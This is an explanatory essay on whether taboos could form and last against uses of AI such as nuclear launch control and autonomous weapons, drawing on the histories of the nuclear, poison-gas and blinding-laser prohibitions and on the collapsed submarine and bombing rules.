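# Could taboos form against particular uses of AI, and would they last?

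## What a taboo is, and how to tell whether one exists

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. In that time, nuclear-armed states have fought, and sometimes lost, wars against opponents without them. They have signed treaties that limit the testing, number and spread of nuclear weapons, but none that bans them outright from using one. Many scholars attribute part of this restraint to a taboo, a norm so strong that people treat the forbidden act as wrong in itself and hardly consider it as an option.

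Three uses of artificial intelligence are the main candidates for a prohibition of the same kind: AI control of nuclear launch, killing by autonomous weapon systems without a human decision, and AI help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapon systems select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. People who want to rule out such uses often speak of red lines, meaning uses that they declare unacceptable in all circumstances, but declaring a red line does not create a taboo.

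### Five reasons for holding back

Suppose a president is losing a war. Enemy troops have landed on a beach with no civilians nearby, her army is about to collapse, and she has a small nuclear weapon that would stop the landing. She does not use it, and outsiders can't tell which of several quite different explanations is right.

A leader may hold back from using a nuclear weapon because she fears that the enemy or its ally would answer with one. That is deterrence, and it disappears if the other side can no longer strike back. She may think instead that the world would treat her country as an outcast, and that she would be ending a long record of restraint that has protected her own people too. Then she is keeping up a tradition of non-use, which states maintain for the sake of reputation and precedent. If she is desperate enough, she may decide that using the weapon is worth those consequences.

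Or she may hold back out of habit, because everybody has always put nuclear weapons in a separate class and she expects them to go on doing so. This is a convention, a practice that each party keeps up because it expects the others to. If her lawyers tell her that she has ratified a treaty against using the weapon, she is under a treaty obligation, which she can look for exceptions to or withdraw from. A taboo is restraining her only if nobody in the room mentions the weapon at all, or if someone does and the others recoil before anyone has weighed the consequences.

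Real decisions mix these motives. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) examined American records on Korea in 1950 and found worries about a small stockpile, a shortage of good targets, foreign opinion and immorality. Sometimes the same official had several of these worries.

A taboo is an extreme case of a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a survey of the research, reports general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" distinguishes norms from conventions. Driving on the wrong side of the road is dangerous and breaks a convention, but a driver who runs someone over and speeds away has broken a norm, and other people think less of him for it. That disgrace is called stigma. It attaches to an act or a weapon and falls on whoever commits the act or uses the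 weapon. Finnemore and Sikkink treat stigma as the usual sign that someone has broken a norm.

### Taboo, tradition or convention

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons. She says the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Nuclear weapons could therefore go unused for a long time for reasons other than a taboo. She also calls the taboo a "bright line" norm, meaning that any use, of any size, would immediately put everyone in a new and frightening world.

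She admits that the fit with ordinary taboos is imperfect. International law contains no general ban on using nuclear weapons, and some states are allowed to own them, train with them and plan to fire them, whereas the Hindu taboo on eating beef does not allow people to keep a supply of it. She defends the word partly because leaders used it themselves. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, complained about a taboo that he wanted to remove in 1953, only eight years after the weapons were last used.

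T. V. Paul, another political scientist, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word for the nonuse of nuclear weapons. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, treated "taboo" and "tradition of nonuse" as near synonyms, though he warned that he meant "taboo" only loosely. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, distinguished the two. A real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, he argued, yet nuclear-armed states write strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances, and their leaders have considered it in many crises. In his more modest explanation, states deter themselves because the effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that carrying one out would badly damage their reputation. The resulting tradition partly restrains them, and it can change if circumstances press hard enough.

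Tannenwald had already addressed a version of this objection. She wrote that prohibitions are seldom complete at first and develop by narrowing the exceptions people will accept. By 2005 nuclear use had become unthinkable for almost every purpose except "last resort", and the meaning of that phrase had changed over time. The two accounts disagree partly about how strictly to define "taboo", but also about how much pressure the restraint could withstand. Anyone who relies on the restraint would draw different practical advice from each account on that second point.

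Drawing on bargaining theory, the economist Thomas Schelling described the non-use of nuclear weapons as a convention in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). It arose "as if by compact", although nobody signed anything. By about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives, so destructive power could not explain the convention. Nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique. The line falls between none and some because there is no other obvious place to stop. Once a small bomb is acceptable, a slightly larger one is hard to refuse, and Schelling compares this to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink. Such a boundary has salience, meaning that it stands out to all sides without their having to agree on it in words.

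Such a convention can bind even those who deny it exists. Schelling notes that through the 1960s Soviet officials insisted any war in Europe would be nuclear, while their government spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. That spending made sense only if they thought a non-nuclear war was possible.

These accounts differ most over what would happen after a single violation. Suppose one state fires one small nuclear weapon at an invasion fleet and wins. Tannenwald thinks this would certainly damage the taboo severely, and would destroy it unless other states responded with extremely strong measures to rebuild it. Paul thinks a violation without adverse consequences for the violator could undermine the whole basis of the restraint, since other nuclear states would then have a precedent and states without the bomb would have a reason to get one. Schelling says nobody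 knows. The attack might repeat the horror of Hiroshima and strengthen the revulsion against nuclear weapons, or it might show that they can shorten a war. He thought much would depend on whether the user had kept to military targets and could claim to be defending itself.

If this last possibility holds, a neat, successful, defensible first use would harm the convention more than an atrocity would. That should worry anyone who hopes for a taboo on a technology whose promoters advertise its precision.

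### How a norm grows

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life of a norm in three stages, with different people and motives at work in each.

The first stage is emergence. Individuals with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a widely accepted practice is wrong. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. He wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals, at a time when commanders regarded captured medical personnel as spoils of war. At this stage, the norm's advocates rely on argument and emotion, and need an organisation to work from.

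If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put at about a third of all states. A cascade follows, in which governments adopt the norm because others have, even without a protest movement at home pushing them. They want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. Women's suffrage shows the change of pace. Twenty states adopted it between 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls Convention in the United States, and 1930. Some forty-eight more did in the next twenty years.

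Which states adopt a norm matters as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. In the campaign to ban land mines, France and Britain were critical because they made mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. By the same reasoning, a hundred governments without nuclear weapons could renounce AI control of nuclear launch without much effect.

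The final stage is internalization, when people stop debating the norm and conform almost automatically. Few people now discuss whether slavery is useful, for example. A taboo in the full sense is a norm that has reached this stage. Tannenwald traces American attitudes to nuclear weapons along a similar path. There was no taboo in 1945. During the Korean War a norm was emerging, but it restrained officials mostly through the political damage that breaking it would cause. By the Gulf War of 1991, officials largely took the norm for granted.

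Many norms never reach the tipping point. According to the research Finnemore and Sikkink review, clear and specific norms seem more likely to reach it than vague and complicated ones. So do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, particularly when the chain from cause to effect is short. It also helps if a new norm resembles an old one. Presenting a new norm as part of an established one to make it acceptable is called grafting. For example, the ban on chemical weapons was grafted onto the long-standing ban on poison.

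### Three tests for a taboo

Non-use alone does not prove that a taboo exists. Navies stopped ramming ships because guns and torpedoes worked better, not because they thought ramming was wrong. Tannenwald acknowledges that it is notoriously hard to establish why something did not happen. The nuclear case is harder than most because the major powers also fought no conventional war with each other during the years of non-use. Luck may also have played a part. Showing that a taboo exists requires three other kinds of evidence.

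The first test is restraint under temptation, which requires that someone had the weapon, stood to gain from using it, and could have done so without suffering the same in return. The literature therefore concentrates on wars between nuclear states and opponents without nuclear weapons, such as the American war in Vietnam, the Falklands war and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Schelling found the Afghan case the most striking. The Soviet Union faced a costly and humiliating defeat, yet he could not recall any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons to escape it. The test is hard to apply because temptation depends on military utility, meaning how much a weapon helps its user compared with the available alternatives, and even generals can disagree about that, as they did in Korea over whether there were any targets worth hitting with nuclear weapons.

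The reasons people give are also evidence of a taboo. Tannenwald reasons that if fear and calculation explain why nuclear weapons have not been used again, the records should show officials discussing escalation, stockpiles and targets. If a taboo explains it, some officials should also say that using them is simply wrong, or that "we" do not do such things. An official who does not share the taboo may still weigh other people's outrage in his decision, which shows that the norm exists but not that he accepts it. The evidence is stronger when an official rejects using the weapons because he thinks it is wrong in itself. Tannenwald also looks at who had to justify their position. In 1945 it was the few who doubted that the United States should drop the bomb, and later it was those who wanted to use it again.

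Leaders flatter themselves in memoirs, so a witness like Dulles is especially valuable, because he had no motive to invent a taboo that he wanted to be rid of. A deeper problem is that the strongest norms leave the least evidence. As Finnemore and Sikkink point out, people who have fully internalized a norm do not discuss whether to follow it. If the archive doesn't mention an option, leaders may have found it unthinkable, or they may have thought it useless and not bothered to say so. But if a weapon would plainly have helped and nobody brought it up, that is good evidence for a taboo.

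The remaining test is whether others condemn a breach of the rule, including governments with no stake in the quarrel, and whether the culprit denies it or makes excuses. When the United States explained at length why it still needed land mines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as proof of an emerging norm, since without one there would have been nothing to explain. This evidence is thin for nuclear weapons, because nobody has used them in war since 1945.

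These standards are hard to meet when a technology is young. If no state lets software launch nuclear weapons, that may be only because generals don't trust the software. There would be better evidence of a taboo if they still refused when the software worked well and offered a real advantage.

### The argument against an AI taboo

The sceptical case about AI runs as follows:

1. Norms of non-use have formed and held only under four conditions: a clear line, breaches that others can see, a bearable cost of restraint, and stigma.
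2. The AI uses that matter most lack most of these conditions.
3. So no taboo on those uses will form, or if one does, it will not last.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the conditions. A bomb is either nuclear or not, so the line is clear. Nobody can set one off over a city in secret. States with strong conventional forces could usually manage without one, so they gave up little by holding back. The pictures from Hiroshima made people horrified by the weapon and by anyone who might use it again.

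AI looks different because it is continuous, dual-use and invisible. "Continuous" means that its role in a decision grows by small steps. A program may filter radar data, then rank the possible threats, then recommend a response, then carry out that response unless an officer objects within thirty seconds. At some point the human has stopped deciding, but no single step marks the change. The sceptic concludes that there is no clear line on which to base a norm.

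"Dual-use" means that the same equipment, knowledge or software serves harmless and harmful purposes. A model that can help a researcher design a vaccine has learned much of what would help someone else make a pathogen more dangerous. Software that finds wounded soldiers in drone footage can also find soldiers to attack. This makes restraint harder, because giving up the harmful use may mean giving up some of the good one, and a state that does so may fear that its rivals will not.

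"Invisible" means that the use leaves little for outsiders to see. A missile makes the same crater whether a person or a program chose the target, and a conversation in which a chatbot explains how to culture a bacterium leaves no trace that a neighbouring country could detect. This makes attribution difficult. Attribution ordinarily means establishing who committed an act, but for AI it also includes establishing whether a machine or a person made the decision. Difficult attribution also weakens stigma, because it is hard to disgrace a government for something that nobody can show it did.

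The findings that Finnemore and Sikkink collect concern which features make a norm more likely to succeed. They don't show that a norm without those features must fail, so they don't support the word "only" in the first premise. Finnemore and Sikkink also report that Richard Price, who studied the chemical weapons taboo, rejects the idea that something intrinsic to gas explains its prohibition. Tannenwald similarly argues that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and then defend it as warheads got smaller. If she is right, a technology without an obvious line at the start may still get one later. The sceptic's position is much stronger if salience has to come from the technology itself.

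## How nuclear weapons, poison gas and blinding lasers were set apart

People who hope for a taboo on some use of AI tend to cite nuclear weapons, poison gas and blinding lasers as earlier successes. Nuclear weapons are the only one of the three where shame worked without a legal ban, since their owners have accepted no general treaty against using them. Governments signed a treaty against gas shells in 1899, before any army had them as a standard weapon, and banned blinding lasers by treaty in 1995, before they were widely used.

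The three histories also bear on whether a clear line has to come from the technology itself.

### Nuclear weapons

Tannenwald reports that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American aircraft had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo with ordinary firebombs in March 1945, and most American leaders saw the atomic attacks as a continuation of such bombing.

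Poison gas was another precedent. Armies used it throughout the First World War but mostly avoided it in the Second. In June 1945, some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb suggested that public disapproval might make it unusable in the same way. The War Department later worked hard to play down reports of radiation deaths from Japan, apparently because officials feared that people would class the bomb with poison gas.

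President Truman did more than anyone in those years to set the atomic bomb apart from other weapons. The day after Nagasaki he halted further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency and refused to let the military have them. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a separate category made up of atomic, radiological, lethal chemical and biological weapons. Vannevar Bush, the American official who wrote the phrase, later recalled that he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons.

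Most of the stigma against nuclear weapons came from outside the American government, which did not want it. In 1950 a communist-led peace organisation launched a "ban the bomb" petition that 500 million people signed. The Soviet Union backed it to discredit a weapon in which the Americans were ahead, but many signatories surely meant it. Tannenwald argues that each crisis that passed without a nuclear attack also added to a precedent, and that it hardly mattered whether the reason was a moral scruple or a shortage of bombs.

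With nuclear weapons, the harm came first, the stigma developed over a decade or more, and the law still lags behind both. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons was "generally" unlawful, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. A 2017 treaty bans the weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

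### Poison gas

The horror of death by gas does not seem enough to explain the stigma on it, since high explosive also kills horribly and nobody has managed to ban it. People also disagreed about how horrible gas was, as Price (2013) found in *The World's Red Line* by comparing what they wrote about it after the First World War. Wilfred Owen wrote a famous poem about a gassed soldier, but the soldiers in *All Quiet on the Western Front* find tanks more horrifying. B. H. Liddell Hart, a military strategist who had been through a gas attack, later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, the veterans' organisation, declared it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Many people disagreed with Liddell Hart and the Legion.

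Price puts more weight on a diplomatic accident. The delegates to the Hague peace conference of 1899 wanted to go home with some agreements, and gas shells were easy to give up because nobody had them yet. The signatories promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The United States refused. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody could yet prove such a shell to be inhumane. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, cites a member of the American commission who noticed "a certain disposition" to "attach odium" to this refusal, even though the weapon did not yet exist.

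The declaration failed almost at once as a restraint. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the opposing trenches. The declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany could claim to have kept to its wording. Before long both sides were firing gas shells, in clear breach of it.

In Price's account, the declaration did change the terms of the argument. People condemned other weapons for particular uses, such as attacks on civilians or shipwrecked sailors, but they argued about gas even when its only victims were soldiers in a trench, because states had already outlawed it. After the war Amos Fries, an American general, wanted gas treated exactly like explosive shells, with limits only on its use against cities and noncombatants, but his view did not prevail.

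The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in any form, closing the gap that had left room for gas released from cylinders. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, a course on the subject, calls it a direct descendant of the 1899 declaration. States could still make and store gas, and most of those that joined reserved the right to use it against anyone who broke the Protocol, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first. The United States did not join until 1975. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went much further. It banned producing, possessing or transferring the weapons and set up an international body of inspectors to check compliance.

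The Convention also had to allow for peaceful uses of toxic chemicals, and rules on AI would face a similar problem. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and factories use phosgene, another gas of the First World War, to make plastics. A list of forbidden substances would therefore either miss weapons or shut down industries. The drafters instead used the general purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces this idea to technical committees at the League of Nations in the years before 1934. The criterion shows that rules can separate permitted from forbidden uses of a dual-use technology. However, inspectors can weigh chlorine, and it is less clear what they would measure in software.

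In *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, Moon (2008) finds that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on an older taboo against poison. Military manuals have long treated poisoning as the act of a criminal rather than a soldier, because it is treacherous and cannot be seen. If that is right, secrecy can be part of what makes an act disgraceful, so stigma could also attach to hidden uses of AI. Price considers an inborn aversion to poison too easy an explanation on its own.

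The record of the 1899 conference gives some support to each of them. The delegates banned poison and poisoned weapons with no real discussion, as though the ban were obvious. But they dealt with gas shells separately, in a subcommission on explosives, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had regarded gas as poison. Probably the old taboo made it easy to compare gas to poison, but it took politics to get the comparison accepted.

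Luck and the interests of powerful states also strengthened the taboo against gas. Few civilians encountered gas in the First World War, so it stayed strange and frightening while people got used to bombs. Armies didn't use it on European battlefields in the Second World War, in good part because they feared retaliation, but their restraint later became a moral argument against gas. When American senators discussed Iraq's gas attacks of the 1980s, they remarked that even Hitler hadn't used it in battle, though none of them knew why. Once the great powers had nuclear weapons, gas looked like a poor country's substitute, which gave them a strong reason to treat it as a weapon of outcasts. By late 2013, only six states remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

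An explanation that relies on so many accidents is hard to test. Price himself wonders whether the United States would have used gas against Japan if the island campaigns had dragged on, since Truman did not seem to share Roosevelt's dislike of gas. But the order of events supports his explanation. The prohibition came sixteen years before the first large attack, so the horrors of that attack can't have caused it.

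### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973 (Laser Focus World, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*), but the idea drew little interest for about twenty years. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that when Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986, a few governments interested in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

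The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied what lasers do to the retina, compared blindness with other battle injuries and examined its psychological effects. This work was needed because opponents of a ban could reasonably ask whether it was better to be blinded than killed. A laser aimed at one soldier also spares the people around him. Doswald-Beck found that officials readily accepted limits on harm to civilians but struggled with the idea of limits on what one may do to an enemy soldier in combat.

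The campaign against blinding lasers had no laser victims to show, so it grafted its case onto the existing taboo against gas. In 1994 the Red Cross published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined the campaign.

In the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair and advertised in a leaflet that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The American army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer regard the problem as imaginary or as confined to a few rich armies. The Red Cross was warning that a blinding laser would cost no more than an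 ordinary rifle. Human Rights Watch, in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), reports that this prospect helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

In January 1995 the United States was the only government that openly opposed a new treaty on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch published an investigation of the American programmes in May, members of Congress wrote letters, and the Pentagon carried out a review. On 1 September, three weeks before the negotiating conference opened in Vienna, the defence secretary William Perry announced that his department now prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently. The conference had met mainly to strengthen the rules on landmines. Those talks broke down, but the delegates were able to agree on blinding lasers, much as delegates in 1899 had been able to agree on gas shells. On 13 October 1995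 they adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which the parties can add protocols on new kinds of weapon.

The Red Cross had wanted one broad sentence, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited," but the final text was a careful compromise in four articles.

- **Article 1** forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone either. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have excused any weapon that also did something else. The delegates therefore added that a weapon is covered even if blinding is only one of its combat functions.
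- **Article 2** requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid blinding people permanently with their other lasers. An earlier draft would have forbidden anyone to use any laser for blinding. Britain and the United States resisted it because their soldiers constantly use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and might have faced war crimes charges after an accident.
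- **Article 3** leaves lawful any blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment.
- **Article 4** defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight. The threshold is vision worse than 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200.

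These rules still allow an army to dazzle people with a laser, because the damage isn't permanent, and to build and store the forbidden weapon. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections, which nobody had time to negotiate. A proposal for governments to consult each other about compliance also lapsed for lack of time.

The exception for optical equipment is the most troubling. A laser fired at a camera breaks the camera, but one fired at binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate and so cannot count as incidental. Her reading seems the natural one, but an army that wanted to reject it could find some support in the exception's wording. Delegates added the exception in a late informal session, apparently to win over governments that would not otherwise accept Article 2.

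The numerical threshold of 20/200 is somewhat arbitrary. An eye specialist told the delegates that it measures blurring, which suits cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegates still insisted on a figure so that they could tell whether someone had violated the Protocol, and 20/200 came from the only internationally recognised scale.

The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that same October. The Protocol came into force in 1998, and the United Nations treaty record for the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists 109 parties. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, suggests that the stigma may have restrained even states that have not joined. One objection is that armies never wanted the weapon much.

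### Two rules that collapsed

Submarines were a harder case, because navies wanted them badly. In treaties of 1930 and 1936, the naval powers agreed that submarines had to treat merchant ships as surface warships would. Unless a ship refused to stop or resisted a search, a submarine could not sink it until the passengers and crew were in a place of safety. Lifeboats did not count unless land or another vessel was close by. Germany accepted the rule in 1936. The rule was precise, a breach would be obvious, and public anger over Germany's sinking of the liner *Lusitania* in 1915 had given it moral force.

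But a submarine is cramped, slow and easy to damage, and it survives by hiding. A captain who surfaced to inspect a freighter risked being shot at or reported by radio. Obeying the rule therefore meant giving up most of the submarine's military value. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Dönitz had broken the 1936 rule but did not base his sentence on that breach, citing British and American conduct. By then every major navy had done the same thing, so none was in a position to stigmatize it.

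Early limits on bombing from the air did not last. In 1899 the Hague delegates banned the dropping of explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because they expected more accurate airships soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed a renewal. Britain, which had refused to ratify the original ban, now supported renewing it because it feared that aircraft would threaten its navy. The delegates settled for a rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means". In 1911 an Italian pilot in Libya dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had raided enemy cities.

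Lawyers drafted a fuller code in 1923, which would have outlawed bombing to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted it. In the disarmament talks of 1932 to 1934, the United States proposed abolishing bombers. Some governments replied that a ban would achieve little because a country could convert its airliners into bombers. Unlike gas, bombing had no obvious stopping point once it had begun. Many people accepted a factory as a fair target, and then the district where its workers lived. Aircraft that could barely find a city at night could not have kept to finer distinctions anyway.

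### Rules written before the weapon

When states wrote the interwar rules on submarines, they had already seen the harm these vessels could do, but gas shells, bombing and blinding lasers had no such record when they were first regulated. Scholars have recently asked whether it is worth regulating a weapon before anyone knows its effects. Nobody can say how the technology will develop, enthusiasts exaggerate what it will do, and campaigners have no victims to point to and must rely on analogies. Even so, a comparison of explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers found that early rules are usually worth having, because later lawmakers build on them.

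Explosive bullets are the best evidence for this. In 1868 Russia, which had the bullets, invited other governments to St Petersburg to renounce them. Nineteen states did, all European. Britain insisted that the promise apply only to wars among themselves, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies. When Britain later made the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded in the body without exploding, critics said it violated the spirit of the St Petersburg agreement. The Hague conference banned expanding bullets in 1899. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban because it was worried about its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullet.

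The case for early rules on bombing is weaker. Governments did feel a need to excuse their raids. When France first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, it explained that they were making poison gas. The League of Nations invoked the unadopted code of 1923 to denounce air raids in Spain and China, and in 1977 states finally agreed on formal rules for attacking targets on land from the air. But the early rules did not protect people in Tokyo in 1945, and a theory is very hard to refute if it counts working rules as successes and broken ones as foundations for later rules. A fairer test would be how soon a broken rule recovers. The gas rule was restored in a stronger form within seven years of the armistice, while the bombing rule took more than thirty years to recover.

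The five main cases suggest that, of the sceptic's four conditions, the most important is how much of a military disadvantage restraint would be. Both rules that collapsed covered acts that outsiders could easily see, and the submarine rule was also clear, but states broke them because they thought they might otherwise lose the war. The other conditions were often missing at the start and came later: the bomb had no stigma in 1945, and the ban on gas had a loophole until 1925. Five cases can't prove a general law, particularly when the disadvantage depends partly on what generals believe at the time.

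| Case | Clear line | Breaches others can see | Bearable cost of restraint | Stigma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, though people had to draw it and defend it | Yes | Usually, for states with strong conventional forces | None in 1945; grew from the 1950s | No use in war since 1945 |
| Poison gas | Shells only in 1899; all gas from 1925 | Mostly | Seemed low in 1899; disputed since | Began before the weapon existed | Massive use in 1915–18; uncommon since |
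| Blinding lasers | Yes, by a chosen threshold; dazzling stays lawful | The injury, yes; the weapon's purpose, less so | Yes; armies kept their other lasers | Borrowed from gas | No wide use |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Yes | Yes | No | Strong in peacetime; faded once all sides did it | Collapsed in 1939–41 |
| Bombing of cities | No; "undefended" and "military" were open to dispute | Yes | No, once aircraft improved | Real, but too weak in a total war | Collapsed in both world wars; formal rules in 1977 |

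## Does stigma restrain, or only lack of military use?

Navies broke the submarine rule because obeying it would have cost them too much. Realists, the scholars who explain what states do mainly by power and security, think similar reasoning explains the bans that held. Applied to AI, their argument is short:

1. States give up only weapons that they can do without.
2. Many uses of AI bring large military advantages.
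3. So states will not give up those uses, however shameful people find them.

Poison gas in the Second World War is a good test of the first premise. The major armies expected gas warfare and prepared for it, and when war broke out, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first. They kept that promise even though limits on submarine warfare and bombing broke down.

### Gas in the Second World War

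The most familiar explanation is fear of retaliation. Italy used gas against the Ethiopians in 1936 and Japan used it against the Chinese. Neither victim could do much to retaliate in kind, but the Western powers could. A full taboo would have protected the Ethiopians as well as countries that could retaliate. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, notes that the Axis states knew their enemies had gas, and that the Allies planned to use it only if the other side did so first.

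Perhaps armies stopped using gas because it was a poor weapon. *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, compares gas to bomber airships, which armies also abandoned because they don't work in modern warfare. German plans in 1939 fit this explanation, since they relied on fast armoured columns and gas munitions would have clogged the supply lines. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest agents, was winning without them, and later ran short of raw materials.

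However, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994), an archival study of British and German decisions, found that all the participants saw significant military value in gas. After tests in December 1939, British officers called it "a potential weapon of great value". In July 1944, British planners thought it might help the Allies break through if their advance stalled in Italy or France. General Ochsner, the head of German chemical warfare, believed that surprise gave the attacker a large advantage.

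If surprise was so valuable, each side had reason to fear that the other would strike first, and an accident could easily have started a gas war. Several accidents and local uses occurred. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed some German soldiers. The German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and had twelve soldiers with mustard gas wounds, but let the matter drop. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated water and air. The Allies tried to hide what had happened rather than use it as an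 excuse for gas attacks of their own.

Legro explains this restraint by military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about how it ought to fight. British army officers disliked gas because it involved civilian chemists in their work and complicated the battlefield. The Royal Air Force did not want to replace any of the explosives and incendiaries its bombers carried with gas. German officers valued speed, and gas had slowed them down in the previous war. None of these services looked for a reason to start using gas.

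The Royal Air Force reacted very differently when it liked the method. After German aircraft bombed London by accident in August 1940, Britain attacked Berlin, as air force officials had been urging since the invasion of France. Legro compares seven episodes involving submarines, bombing and gas. In all seven, military culture correctly predicts whether escalation followed, while the usual theory that armed forces always push for escalation is right in only three. He chose and classified the episodes himself, so the perfect score deserves some caution. He set out to explain why accidents did not spread, which is a narrower question than why no leader deliberately ordered a gas attack.

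His account is still awkward for realists, because if a weapon's usefulness depends on what a particular armed service believes, nobody can judge it from the weapon alone.

Little of the officers' dislike was moral. Legro later wrote that the German army and its chemists had no qualms about adding gas to the arsenal. The Pacific war offers better evidence of stigma. American soldiers burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, yet some people on the Allied side thought using gas for the same task would be illegitimate. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii, in which 24 percent favoured starting gas warfare against Japan and another 67 percent would use gas only in retaliation. Soldiers exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons.

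About nine in ten of these soldiers would therefore have used gas in some circumstances, so it was hardly taboo among them. But most still distinguished between using it first and using it in reply, even in a total war against an enemy that had already gassed the Chinese. George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff, was less careful, and in 1945 he proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses Marshall's proposal to argue that a taboo can lose its hold on a person when it conflicts with another norm he takes seriously. A commander's duty to protect his own soldiers could be such a norm.

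Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason gas was not used on the European battlefields, since the Axis states did use it where they had little reason to fear retaliation. Military culture explains well why accidents did not start a gas war. Stigma had a smaller direct effect, though it helped make "no gas" the limit that both sides had promised to respect.

On this evidence, the realist's first premise is only loosely true. Generals thought gas had some value, but they could do without it because they had other ways to fight and their enemies were doing without it too. If states will give up a useful weapon under those conditions, the argument against an AI taboo is weaker than it looks. Realists would then have to show that AI has no good substitute, or that rivals could not be trusted to hold back.

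### What people say about nuclear weapons

Researchers cannot test how a president would decide in a war, so they have run experiments on the public. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on the terrorist group al-Qaeda and compared their willingness to use nuclear and conventional weapons. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those weapons had a better chance of destroying an important target. The public showed only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and few signs of considering their use unthinkable.

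Those who opposed nuclear use mostly worried about setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. In Paul's terms, they supported a tradition rather than a taboo, because they wanted to preserve a rule that protected them.

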